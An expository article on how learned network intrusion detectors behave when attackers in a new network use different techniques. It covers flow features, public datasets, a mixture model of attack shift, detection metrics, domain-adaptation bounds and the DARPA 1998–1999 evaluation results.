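# Learned network intrusion detectors when attackers in a new network use different techniques

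## How a learned intrusion detector works and what can differ between two networks

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises alerts on suspected attacks for security staff to investigate. It typically receives a copy of all traffic that crosses the border router, the device that connects an organisation's network to the internet. Some systems follow rules that a person wrote, while learned detectors use a decision rule that an algorithm derived from many examples of past traffic.

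Reliably labelled examples are hard to obtain. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) point out in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that labelling network data takes expert knowledge, and that an organisation building a detector may have no recorded attacks of its own. It may therefore want to train the detector on labelled traffic from one network, the source network, and use it in another, the target network. The detector sorts traffic into normal and attack in both, but the attackers and their tools may differ, so a detector that caught nearly every attack in the source network can miss many in the target.

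### Rules, labelled examples and models of normal traffic

Snort and Suricata, two widely used open-source tools, rely mainly on signatures, which are hand-written rules that describe known threats, such as a particular string of bytes sent to a particular port. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) describes such systems as accurate on known attacks but weak against new ones, and in need of frequent updates.

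A supervised detector learns from traffic labeled as normal or attack. The training algorithm finds a boundary between the two groups, and the detector classifies new traffic by which side of the boundary it falls on. The detector can catch an attack that nobody has written a rule for if it resembles attacks in the training data.

An anomaly detector learns from normal traffic only and flags whatever departs from it. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Layeghy and Portmann, 2022) builds one from a labelled dataset by deleting the attacks from the training portion and keeping them in the test portion. Unusual traffic is often harmless, but an anomaly detector will flag a rare, legitimate backup job as readily as a break-in. Apruzzese and colleagues nevertheless note that most machine learning now deployed in NIDS products is of this unsupervised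 kind, largely because it needs no labelled attacks.

A new attack technique gets past signatures until someone writes a rule for it. It gets past a supervised detector when its traffic falls on the normal side of the learned boundary. An anomaly detector is trained without attacks, so a change of technique affects it only if the new technique stays closer to normal traffic than the old one did. However, a change in normal traffic affects an anomaly detector directly.

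### From packets to an alert

Computers send data in small chunks called packets. Most learned detectors in this literature work on flow records, each of which summarizes one communication between two machines. The internet standard *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and share common properties. Traditionally, those properties are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol.

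The manual page on *conn.log*, the connection log of the open-source network monitor Zeek, describes a real connection from 5 June 2020, in which a machine requested a web page from testmyids.com. After the usual three-packet handshake, the two computers exchanged a 77-byte request and a 295-byte reply, then closed the connection normally. This took about a quarter of a second, with six packets going out and four coming back. Zeek summarized the ten packets in one line, which holds the addresses and ports, the start time, the duration, the packets and bytes in each direction, a code for how the connection ended, and a short string of letters for the kinds of packet each side sent.

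The flow record contains none of the text of the request or the reply. Flow records are popular because leaving out this text makes them smaller. *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021) notes that most routers and switches can already export records in NetFlow, the format that Cisco introduced in 1996. However, if an attack is hidden in the words of a web form, the record shows only its size and timing.

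The next step turns the record into a feature vector, a fixed list of numbers. Some are copied from the record and others are calculated from it. Ten packets in 0.254 seconds make 39 packets a second, and the average packet is 91 bytes long, so the vector for this connection might begin (0.254, 6, 4, 77, 295, 39, 91). Several of the public datasets rely on a program called CICFlowMeter, which calculates many more features. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* page lists more than 80 for each flow, including the spread of packet sizes, the gaps between packets, counts of control flags, and idle periods. Researchers usually leave the addresses out. As Apruzzese and colleagues explain, if every attack in a dataset comes from one machine, a model that can see addresses will simply memorise that machine's address.

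The detector then maps the vector to a score, often between 0 and 1. In a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees each trained on a random part of the data, the score can be the share of trees that vote "attack". If 12 of 100 trees vote "attack" for the web request above, its score is 0.12, which produces an alert with a threshold of 0.1 but not with a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, and the operator needs labeled traffic to choose a good value. When a detector has just moved to a new network, the only labeled traffic is usually from the old one.

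### One label over many behaviours

Normal traffic is varied, but attacks are an even looser category, because they have little in common except the intent of the person behind them. Datasets also differ in how they divide attacks into families, which are groups with a common aim or method. To compare four datasets, Layeghy and Portmann merged every family into a single class named Attack, so that all four had the same two labels. Most studies of detectors in new networks do something similar.

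Attacks labeled "denial of service" can produce different kinds of traffic. A flood tries to overwhelm a server in a short time, and Apruzzese and colleagues describe two forms, one using a great many tiny communications and the other using fewer, larger ones. Slowloris, a tool that uses minimal bandwidth, opens connections to a web server and keeps them alive with incomplete requests until the server has none left for anyone else. A fast flood may show up as an extreme number of packets per second, whereas Slowloris shows up as connections that last too long. In *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*, Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani ranked 80 features by their usefulness for each attack. Flow duration and the gaps between packets ranked highest for denial of service as a whole.

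In password guessing, an attacker uses a program such as Patator to try a long list of passwords against a login service. Each attempt can look much like a user mistyping a password. The repetition reveals the attack, but a single flow record does not show it. Sharafaldin and colleagues found that the most useful features for detecting password guessing were certain packet flags and the initial window size, which is the amount of data a machine offers to accept at the start of a connection. The window size depends largely on the attacker's operating system and software, so a different guessing tool could change it even if the guessing itself stayed the same.

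Botnet check-ins produce even less traffic. The infected machine contacts its controller at intervals, and in the 2018 dataset the controllers requested a screenshot every 400 seconds. Each contact is small and could look like a program checking for updates. The most useful features for detecting these check-ins were the number and size of bytes leaving the infected machine and the rate of packets coming back. A rule that uses packet rate to separate floods from web browsing would not detect them.

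Some datasets add features computed from more than one flow. KDD Cup 99, the oldest benchmark in common use, counts a machine's connections over the previous two seconds. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, observe that this window misses a slow scan that sends one probe a minute, so the dataset also includes features computed over the last 100 connections, regardless of time. They add that counting connections does not help detect break-ins through a software flaw, because these normally involve a single connection with the evidence in its contents.

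### Attack shift, benign shift and measurement shift

Apruzzese and colleagues treat a flow record as the product of the communication between the machines, the identity of the network (its bandwidth, protocols, open ports and periodic services), and the configuration of the device that writes the records. Any of these can differ between a source and a target network, and the three kinds of shift below roughly correspond to them.

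Attack shift is a difference in the attack traffic. A university might see mostly password guessing against its login servers, while an accountancy firm sees mostly malware that arrived by email. The difference can lie in the attack mix, meaning the share of each family, in the tools within a family, or in families that the source network never met. The two Canadian datasets contain a mild example: the 2017 botnet traffic came from a program named Ares, and the 2018 edition added Zeus, a well-known banking Trojan. (The next section gives attack shift its formal definition.)

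Benign shift is a difference in normal traffic between two networks. A hospital whose scanners send large images to an archive all day has long, high-volume flows that would look alarming in a small law office. A detector trained at the law office could raise alerts on them continually, even if the attackers in both places behaved identically.

Measurement shift is a difference in how the traffic was captured, split into flows or labelled. One router may record a two-hour video call as a single flow and another as dozens. The rule for splitting traffic is often a setting. UDP, a transport protocol, has no formal close, so CICFlowMeter ends a UDP flow after a timeout that the user chooses. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, which developed the tool, gives 600 seconds as an example. With that timeout, two botnet check-ins 400 seconds apart on the same ports would be recorded as one flow,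 but with a timeout of 120 seconds they would be recorded as two.

The way traffic is converted into flows can greatly change the proportion of attacks in a dataset. The University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets* page describes several conversions of the same public dataset, ToN-IoT. Attacks make up 80% of the flows in the university's first NetFlow version, 64% in its second, 39% in its third, and 25% in a version made with CICFlowMeter. The attackers' behaviour was the same in all four, but timeouts, labelling rules and the portion of the capture that each conversion covered could all contribute to the difference.

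In practice the shifts overlap. The same flood tool produces longer flows over a slow link than over a fast one, so the attack traffic depends partly on the network. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that malicious behaviour does not depend on the target network, since a flood is the same attack anywhere and an infected machine will call its controller regardless of other activity. They warn that where this assumption fails, a high detection rate on attacks borrowed from another network gives a false sense of security.

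### How researchers score a detector

A confusion matrix counts a detector's right and wrong decisions. Take an invented test with 10,000 flows, of which 100 are attacks:

| | Detector raises an alert | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack flow | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) |
| Normal flow | 99 (false positives, FP) | 9,801 (true negatives, TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four counts, except AUROC, which needs the scores themselves.

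| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of attack flows that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Share of normal flows that the detector flags, FP / (FP + TN) | 0.01 |
| Precision | Share of alerts that are real attacks, TP / (TP + FP) | 0.45 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.57 |
| MCC (Matthews correlation coefficient) | Correlation between decisions and true labels, from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing: (TP×TN − FP×FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | 0.59 |
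| AUROC (area under the ROC curve) | Chance that a random attack flow scores higher than a random normal flow, across all thresholds; 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking | Needs the scores |

More than half of the alerts in this example are false, although the detector flags only one normal flow in a hundred, because normal flows outnumber attacks 99 to 1. If half of the traffic were attacks, the same detector with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.88. Precision and F1 depend on the share of attacks in the test data, while recall and the false positive rate do not, as long as the flows within each class stay the same. F1 can therefore differ between two networks just because their shares of attacks differ, so comparing it across them can mislead.

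### The public datasets

Operators rarely publish their traffic, so researchers rely on a small set of public datasets, most of them from staged networks. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page describes five days in July 2017 during which software simulated the behavior of 25 users while the team launched attacks on a schedule. The University of New South Wales (UNSW) produced the attacks in UNSW-NB15 with a commercial traffic generator. The generator ran one attack per second for 16 hours and then ten per second for another 15, according to *unsw nb15*, an entry in FKIE-CAD's catalogue of intrusion detection datasets. The proportion of attacks in a staged dataset depends on choices like these attack rates.

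In the table, the shares for UNSW-NB15, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT come from the University of Queensland's second NetFlow version of those datasets. The shares for the KDD datasets are calculated from the record counts of Tavallaee and colleagues, and the share for CIC-IDS2017 from the class counts of Campos.

| Dataset | Year | Origin | Attack share | Attack families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
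| KDD Cup 99 | 1999 | Simulated traffic from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, a US defence research agency | 80% of training records | Denial of service, probing, remote break-in, privilege escalation |
| NSL-KDD | 2009 | Selection from KDD Cup 99 without its duplicate records | 24% in the pool that supplied the training records | As KDD Cup 99 |
| CTU-13 | 2011 | Czech Technical University in Prague; 13 captures | Differs between captures | Botnet |
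| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | UNSW Canberra, traffic generator | 4% (13% in the original records) | Exploits, fuzzing, generic attacks on ciphers, reconnaissance, denial of service, backdoors, shellcode, worms, "analysis" |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 2017 | University of New Brunswick, staged office network | 20% | Denial of service (single and distributed), port scans, password guessing, botnet, web attacks, infiltration |
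| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 2018 | Same institute with Canada's Communications Security Establishment, on Amazon's cloud | 12% | Much as CIC-IDS2017 |
| BoT-IoT | 2018 | UNSW Canberra, Internet of Things testbed | 99.6% | Denial of service (single and distributed), reconnaissance, data theft |
| ToN-IoT | 2020 | UNSW Canberra, Internet of Things testbed | 64% | Scanning, cross-site scripting, denial of service (single and distributed), password attacks, injection, backdoors, interception, ransomware |

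Nearly all flows in BoT-IoT are attacks, so a program that flagged every flow would reach an F1 of 99.8%. Several of the datasets also contain faults, such as wrong labels, that can be mistaken for a change in attacker behaviour.

CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are a natural pair to compare because the same institute built both and used many of the same attack tools. But according to FKIE-CAD's *cse cic ids2018*, the victims grew from 14 machines in one network to 450 machines in six. A detector trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data therefore faces some new attack software and a much larger population of normal users at the same time, and its score alone cannot separate the two effects.

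## What theory says about a change inside the attack class

In theory, a change in the attackers is easy to distinguish from a change in normal traffic, because a simple probability model has a separate term for each. The model also predicts which of a detector's scores should change when only the attackers change.

### Traffic as a mixture

Write x for the feature vector of a flow. N(x) is the distribution of x in normal traffic, meaning how often each vector turns up among normal flows, and A(x) is the distribution of x in attack traffic. If a share p of all flows are attacks, the traffic as a whole has the distribution

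P(x) = (1 − p) N(x) + p A(x).

The attack part is itself a mixture of families:

A(x) = w₁A₁(x) + w₂A₂(x) + … + wₖAₖ(x).

Each subscripted A describes one family's traffic. Its weight w is that family's share of the attack flows, so the weights add up to 1 and together make up the attack mix.

Attack shift is a difference in A between the two networks. The family weights can differ, the traffic within a family can differ, or a family that had zero weight in the source can appear. Benign shift is a difference in N. In both cases, the labels are still "normal" and "attack".

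### The same flow can deserve a different answer

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flow with features x is an attack:

P(attack | x) = p A(x) / [(1 − p) N(x) + p A(x)].

Suppose N and p are the same in both networks. The probability that x is an attack still changes if normal traffic can produce x and attackers produce it more or less often in the new network.

In an invented example, short outgoing connections of a few hundred bytes make up 1% of normal flows and 20% of botnet flows, and no other attack produces them. In the source, botnet traffic is 5% of attacks, so such connections are 1% of attack flows (0.05 × 0.20), the same share as among normal flows. If the training data holds equal numbers of attack and normal flows, such a connection has a 50% probability of being an attack. In a target with the same balance, but where botnet traffic is 70% of attacks, these connections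 are 14% of attack flows, and an identical flow record has a 93% probability of being an attack. With one attack for every thousand normal flows, a more realistic proportion, the probability is 0.1% in the source and 1.4% in the target.

Much of the work on changing data assumes that P(label | x) stays fixed while P(x) changes. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reserve the name covariate shift for that situation. Attack shift generally violates the assumption, even though both networks use the same two labels. The assumption still holds where attack and normal traffic do not overlap, because a vector that only attackers produce has a probability of 1 of being an attack under any mix. Fast floods may come close to this, but quiet attacks such as botnet check-ins do not.

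Moreno-Torres and colleagues sort classification problems by whether the class determines the features or the features determine the class. They put medical diagnosis in the first group, because disease produces symptoms, and credit card fraud in the second. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, had put mobile phone fraud in the first group, because a population of fraudsters generates the suspicious behaviour. Intrusion seems closer to the first group too, since somebody decides to attack and the network flows follow from that decision.

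For problems of this sort, Moreno-Torres and colleagues call a change in p alone prior probability shift. They call a change in the features of a class with p fixed concept shift, and rate it as the hardest type of shift that researchers had tackled. They leave aside the case where both change because they considered it rarer and "impossible to solve". Two organisations will usually differ both in how much they are attacked and in the techniques used against them, so this case is the ordinary one in intrusion detection.

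The term domain adaptation, which covers methods for adjusting a source-trained model with target data, also does not neatly fit attack shifts. *Transfer Learning for Security* (Li, Kundu and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a set of labels together with P(label | x), and domain adaptation as the case where the task is the same and the data differ. By that definition, an attack shift changes the task, so adjusting a model to it is not domain adaptation. Yet the survey applies these methods to intrusion detection and notes that the target network may contain attack types absent from the source.

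### Recall moves and the false positive rate stays

A detector with a fixed threshold flags some feature vectors and passes the rest. Its false positive rate is the share of benign traffic, N, that it flags. This rate does not depend on the attack traffic, A, so a change in the attacks cannot alter it as long as N, the detector and the threshold stay the same. This holds for a random forest, an anomaly detector or a set of hand-written signatures.

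Recall is the share of A that falls in the flagged region. Because A is a weighted sum, recall is a weighted sum too:

recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where each r is the recall for one family. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, conceded in 2000 that treating detection as a yes-or-no problem ignores the fact that some intrusions are harder to detect than others. The formula shows what that costs when the mix changes. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 attack flows in each network.

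| Attack family | Recall | Attack flows in source | Caught in source | Attack flows in target | Caught in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 0.99 | 800 | 792 | 100 | 99 |
| Password guessing | 0.90 | 150 | 135 | 200 | 180 |
| Botnet | 0.10 | 50 | 5 | 700 | 70 |
| All attacks | 0.932 in source, 0.349 in target | 1,000 | 932 | 1,000 | 349 |

Recall falls from 93% to 35%, although the detector is the same and no family has become harder to detect. Botnet flows account for 630 of the 651 attacks it misses in the target. The detector already detected botnet flows poorly in the source, but they made up only one attack in twenty there.

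If each network also has 1,000,000 normal flows and the false positive rate is 0.1%, the detector raises 1,000 false alarms in each. Precision falls from 48% in the source (932 of 1,932 alerts) to 26% in the target (349 of 1,349). Accuracy, the share of all flows classified correctly, barely changes, from 99.89% to 99.84%.

Moving to a new network can also raise recall. A detector that goes from the target mix to the source mix gains as much recall as this one lost. If only the mix changes, recall stays between that of the worst family and that of the best, here 0.10 and 0.99. Anyone who knows the recall for each family can calculate it for any mix, but a single figure for all attacks applies only to the mix that produced it.

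Researchers often prefer AUROC because it does not depend on p, the share of attacks in the test data. But it also depends on the mix of attack families. With normal traffic fixed, the AUROC for all attacks is the average of the family AUROCs, weighted by each family's share of attacks. If the family AUROCs are 0.999 for floods, 0.98 for password guessing and 0.70 for botnet traffic, the overall AUROC is 0.98 with the source mix and 0.79 with the target mix.

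In the journal *Machine Learning*, Webb and Ting's *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* (2005) warned against using ROC curves to predict performance when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach replied in the same journal, defending the curves for problems in which the class produces the features, but they accepted this exception. They gave the example of phone fraud, where honest customers and fraudsters each fall into groups with different habits. If some groups grow faster than others, the true and false positive rates can change.

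The claim about false positives assumes that attackers have no effect on the features of normal flows, and some features break this assumption. With the two-second connection counts in KDD Cup 99, for example, a normal visit to a web server during a flood gets a very different vector from the same visit on a quiet day. A flood can also slow a shared link and lengthen the normal connections on it. In both cases, a change in the attacks also changes N.

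### New tools and new families

A new attack tool can change the recall for a family, whereas a change in the mix of families does not. For example, if attackers switch to a password-guessing program with a different initial window size, and recall for the password-guessing family drops from 0.90 to 0.30, overall recall falls from 0.932 to 0.842 with the source mix otherwise unchanged.

A new family adds a term to the sum. If it accounts for 20% of attack flows and the old families keep their relative shares, overall recall is 0.8 × 0.932 plus 0.2 times the recall for the new family, which could be almost anything. A new kind of flood still has to send many packets, so a detector trained on older floods may well catch it. If a family's flow records look exactly like normal traffic, its recall equals the false positive rate, 0.1% here, and overall recall drops to 0.746.

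An operator who knows the target network's mix of attacks can use source data to predict how the change in mix will affect recall, but source data can't give the recall for a tool or family it doesn't contain. Whether a change counts as a new mix or a new tool depends partly on how finely the data is labelled. For example, a move from fast floods to Slowloris looks like a new tool if the label is "denial of service", but it is only a change in the mix if the source data contains both programs and labels them separately.

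### A bound on the error in the target network

The worked example relied on knowing the target's attacks. Learning theory offers a guarantee that needs less. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not assume that P(label | x) is the same in both places, which makes their result a better fit for attack shift than the theory of covariate shift. For any rule h from a chosen set of possible rules, such as all linear classifiers on the same features, they prove that, leaving sampling error aside,

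target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ.

Error means the share of all flows that the rule gets wrong. Source error is easy to estimate, because the source has labels.

The quantity d measures how far apart the two networks' traffic is, relative to this set of rules. Each pair of rules disagrees on some share of flows in the source and some share in the target, and d is twice the largest gap between those two shares over all pairs. Ben-David and colleagues use this measure because a difference in traffic matters only if it changes how often some pair of rules disagrees.

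λ is the error of the best joint classifier. Among all the rules in the set, take the one with the lowest sum of source error and target error, and call it h\*. That sum is λ. If no single rule does well in both networks, λ is large, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good detector for the target.

The bound follows from three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the share of target flows on which h and h\* disagree. By the definition of d, that share is at most ½ d larger than the share of source flows on which they disagree. Two rules can disagree on a flow only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of source flows on which h and h\* disagree is at most the sum of their source errors.

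Estimating d does not require target labels. It requires training a classifier to tell source flows from target flows, regardless of which are attacks. The value of d is 0 if the best classifier does no better than guessing, and 2 if it separates the networks perfectly. Strictly, this classifier has to come from a richer set, built from the disagreements between pairs of the original rules. The best one is usually too hard to compute, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate it with an ordinary trained classifier.

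An estimate from a finite sample adds a further term to the bound:

4 √[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m].

Here m is the number of unlabelled flows from each network, V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million flows from each network, a modest V of 50 and a δ of 5%, this term is about 0.15, which is 150 times the share of attacks in the worked example.

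Rare attacks cause a deeper problem that a larger sample can't fix, because the bound can hold even for a detector that misses every attack. If the networks differ only in their attack distribution, ½ d can be no larger than p, the share of traffic that is attacks. In the worked example p is about 0.1% and the source error is 0.107%, so without λ the bound could be as high as 0.207%. A detector that missed every attack in the target network while raising the same 1,000 false alarms would have an error of 0.200%, which is within that bound.

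Benign shift has the opposite effect. A classifier could probably easily distinguish a hospital's flows from a small law office's. That would put d near 2 and the bound near or above 1, where it guarantees little or nothing because error can't exceed 1.

One response is to treat the classes separately, as *ADAPT* (2025) does for malware detection, which classifies programs rather than network flows. It extends a related error bound by letting malicious and benign samples shift by different amounts, on the reasoning that malware changes more. The total error then depends on the proportions of the two classes. A version for network traffic would show a large change in the attack class even when attacks are rare, but measuring that change requires knowing which target flows are attacks.

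No statistical method can measure λ without labels from the target network, because one of the two errors that λ adds together is the error on the target. For example, two target networks could have identical flow records, each showing 700 short contacts to an outside server at regular intervals. In one network a program is checking for updates, and in the other a botnet is checking in. The value of d and the detector's alerts are the same for both networks, but the labels differ, and so does the recall.

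Tasche (2023) notes that, in general, many joint distributions of features and labels fit the same observed features, so even estimating the share of each class in the target is an ill-posed problem unless one restricts the possibilities. One such restriction is to assume that normal traffic and each attack family's traffic stay the same. If the families differ enough in their features, unlabelled target traffic could then reveal the new attack mix. But a single new tool or family would make the assumption false, and the unlabelled data might not show it.

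A small λ is not very reassuring either. A rule that never raises an alert is wrong only on attacks, so if the set includes that rule, λ is at most p in the source plus p in the target.

Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a blend of data from the two networks, weighting errors on labelled target data by α and source errors by 1 − α. The blended error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ). Training on labelled target flows therefore reduces the influence of both d and λ, though a small sample adds noise. Methods that only make unlabelled traffic from the two networks look alike aim to reduce d but do not control λ.

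### Closed worlds and rare attacks

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked in *Outside the Closed World* why operators used so few of the many learned detectors that academics had published. They answered that machine learning is much better at recognising things that resemble past examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and wanted mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal examples and flags whatever departs from them. This is sound only in a closed world, where those examples cover everything normal that can happen, and network traffic is far too varied for that.

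In the mixture model, an anomaly detector needs the source's N to cover the target's N. A supervised detector also needs the source's A to cover the target's A. *IDSMorph* (2026) attributes the poor transfer of recent detectors to static assumptions that define normal behaviour through fixed boundaries. It concludes that having the same attack categories in both networks is not enough for good transfer.

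The closed-world argument is strongest as a reason to doubt that learned detectors can catch new kinds of attack. It is weaker for variants of known attacks, because a variant may share the feature that made the original detectable. The share of real attack traffic made up of such variants has to be measured.

Sommer and Paxson also stressed that mistakes cost more in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning, since analysts must investigate false alarms and a single missed attack can do serious damage. Axelsson had already worked out why small error rates matter so much. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, make the share of intrusive records 2 in 100,000. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real, which is the same thing as precision:

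P(intrusion | alarm) = p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate].

With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alarms are real. If recall is 0.7, 58% are real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real even with perfect recall, which at this site means roughly 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. Axelsson argued, from studies of operators in power stations and other plants, that people would stop trusting the alarms well before the share of real ones fell that low.

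Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits how useful a detector can be. Attack shift complicates this a little, because lower recall also reduces precision. The ratio of real to false alarms is proportional to recall and inversely proportional to the false positive rate, so a fall in recall from 0.932 to 0.349 cuts the ratio by a factor of 2.7. With Axelsson's base rate and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision falls from 65% to 41%. But benign shift can easily raise the false positive rate tenfold or more, which reduces precision much more.

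### Failures to look for in test results

The model points to four failures that a test may show, and they do not all have the same cause.

Attack shift alone is enough to cause silent misses. The detector raises no alert on the new attacks, so the operator sees fewer alerts than before (1,349 instead of 1,932 in the worked example), and nothing in the alert queue points to a problem. The flows that pass also look safe. Axelsson's calculation, applied to flows without an alert, shows that more than 99.9% of them are normal even in the target network, because nearly all flows are. Aggregate scores can hide the failure too. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the detectors caught none of the attacks from families left out of training, but F1 still exceeded 0.998 because normal flows dominated the score.

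The other sign that only the attacks have changed is a fall in precision with no rise in false alarms, as in the drop from 48% to 26%. Precision also falls when attacks make up a smaller share of the target traffic, so a test needs to report recall as well. Axelsson found an early example in Lincoln Laboratory's evaluation for DARPA, where detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks but false alarm rates did not rise to match. He suspected that the testers had varied the attacks between training and test data but not the background traffic. He could not check because US export restrictions kept the data from him, but his explanation fits the mixture model. By the same logic, a rise in the false positive rate at a fixed threshold usually means that normal traffic or its measurement has changed.

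Either attack shift or benign shift can leave a detector with the wrong threshold. If a new tool's flows score lower than the old tool's but still higher than most normal flows, the detector still ranks traffic fairly well, but the threshold is too high. In the entropy work, for example, AUROC on traffic from a later period remained between 0.84 and 0.86 while the detection rate at the old threshold was 0.08. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the attacks but cause more false alarms. Under benign shift, the threshold may instead be too low. A threshold that gave a false positive rate of 0.1% in the law office might give 2% in the hospital, which means 20,000 false alarms per million normal flows and, with recall still at 0.932, a precision of 4.5%. Attack shift alone can invalidate a guarantee about recall, but it cannot raise the false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

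Confident wrong answers are harder to repair because moving the threshold does not help. Suppose every short, regular contact in the source data came from update programs. A random forest trained on that data might give a botnet check-in a score of 0.02, the same as a real update, and any threshold low enough to catch the botnet would flag the updates too. A decision tree also cannot mark a flow as unfamiliar. It assigns every flow to one of its leaves and bases the answer on the training flows in that leaf, however different they were. Attack shift alone can produce confident misses, but confident false alarms, such as a score of 0.97 for a hospital's nightly image transfer, require a change in normal traffic or in how it is measured.

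## Tests on attacks left out of training within one network

The simplest way to imitate new attack techniques is a held-out attack test, in which researchers record traffic on one network, remove some of the attacks from the training data, and keep them in the test data. The normal flows in both sets come from the same users and machines, and the same software produces the flow records. In the mixture model, A changes while N stays the same or nearly the same, so a fall in recall is easy to attribute to the change in attacks. The false positive rate serves as a check, because it should hardly move if only the attacks have changed.

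The design leaves out much of what happens when a detector moves between real networks. It does not measure false alarms on unfamiliar normal traffic, and the result depends on which attacks the researchers hold out. Holding out one port scanner while training on a similar one will show a smaller effect than holding out every scan. Usually one team stages all the attacks from the same few machines, so a held-out attack can share accidental traits with the training attacks, such as the attacker's operating system. The detector may then catch it for a reason that would not apply to anyone else's attack.

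### The DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the first large tests of this kind for DARPA. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe the 1998 round in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. They built a private network that imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, browsed copies of real websites and logged in to distant machines. The team launched more than 300 instances of 38 types of automated attack. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic with labelled attacks, then ran them on two more weeks of unlabelled traffic, which contained 120 attacks, some of types absent from the training data.

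The attacks belonged to the four families later used in KDD Cup 99: denial of service, probing (scanning for machines and weaknesses), remote break-in (gaining access to a machine without an account on it) and privilege escalation (turning an ordinary account into full control). The team compared systems at 10 false alarms a day, which is a false positive rate of 0.015% with about 66,000 normal sessions a day.

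At that rate, the two best systems in each attack family caught on average between 63% and 93% of the attacks whose types had appeared in training. They caught fewer than 25% of new types of denial of service and remote break-in attacks. Their detection rates for new probes and new privilege escalation attacks did not differ significantly from their rates for old ones. Overall, the best systems missed roughly half of the new attacks. The samples were small, and Lippmann and colleagues put two standard deviations at 12 to 18 percentage points, so only the large differences are informative.

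New probes resembled old ones. Saint and Mscan, scanners that were new in the test data, contacted more than 100 ports or addresses in a short time, as the scanners in the training data did. New privilege escalation attacks exploited different flaws, but many still ended with an attacker typing commands in a session with full control, which the systems had learned or been given rules to detect. In the other two families, the new attacks used different network services and mechanisms.

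The three best general-purpose systems missed every instance of nine of the 15 new types. Some of these were well hidden, such as one that disguised the attacker's commands as an ordinary web visit once a day. Others were conspicuous to anyone who looked in the right place, such as the mailbomb, which sent about 10,000 identical messages to one user within seconds. Most systems also missed a version of an old attack, an illicit file download, in which the only change Lippmann and colleagues mention is smaller files.

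Only two of these six systems learned from data. One applied data mining to network traffic, and the other trained neural networks on a machine's system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Three of the others were expert systems with hand-written signatures, and the last searched nightly copies of a machine's files for traces of a break-in. The best system, one of the expert systems, caught about 75% of all attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day, using the machines' own logs as well as network traffic. The data mining system used only network traffic and caught 64% at 20 false alarms a day. When restricted to the same traffic, the expert system did about as well as the data mining system. Lippmann and colleagues concluded that neither approach detected new attacks with high accuracy. The 1998 results therefore show a weakness of detectors that rely on past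 examples, whether a person or an algorithm wrote the rules.

DARPA's next round focused mainly on new attacks. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, covers eight participating groups and more than 200 instances of 58 attack types, some of them against Windows NT, which the 1998 round had not included. The training data contained two weeks of normal traffic and one week with a few attacks. The average detection rate was 72% for undisguised old attacks and 19% for new ones.

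The detection rates in the table cover old, new and disguised attacks together and are measured at no more than 10 false alarms a day. The last two columns show the best system's result for each attack type, regardless of false alarms.

| Family | Old, undisguised attacks | New attacks | Best detection rate, by victim machine | Types of which the best system caught half or fewer | Types that no system caught |
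|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 49 | 15 | 63% to 88% | 5 | 2 |
| Probing | 14 | 4 | 60% to 80%; 46% for scans of the whole network | 5 | 3 |
| Remote break-in | 37 | 13 | 50% to 67%; at most 40% on Windows NT | 5 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | 13 | 13 | 100% on Solaris; at most 40% elsewhere | 6 | 2 |

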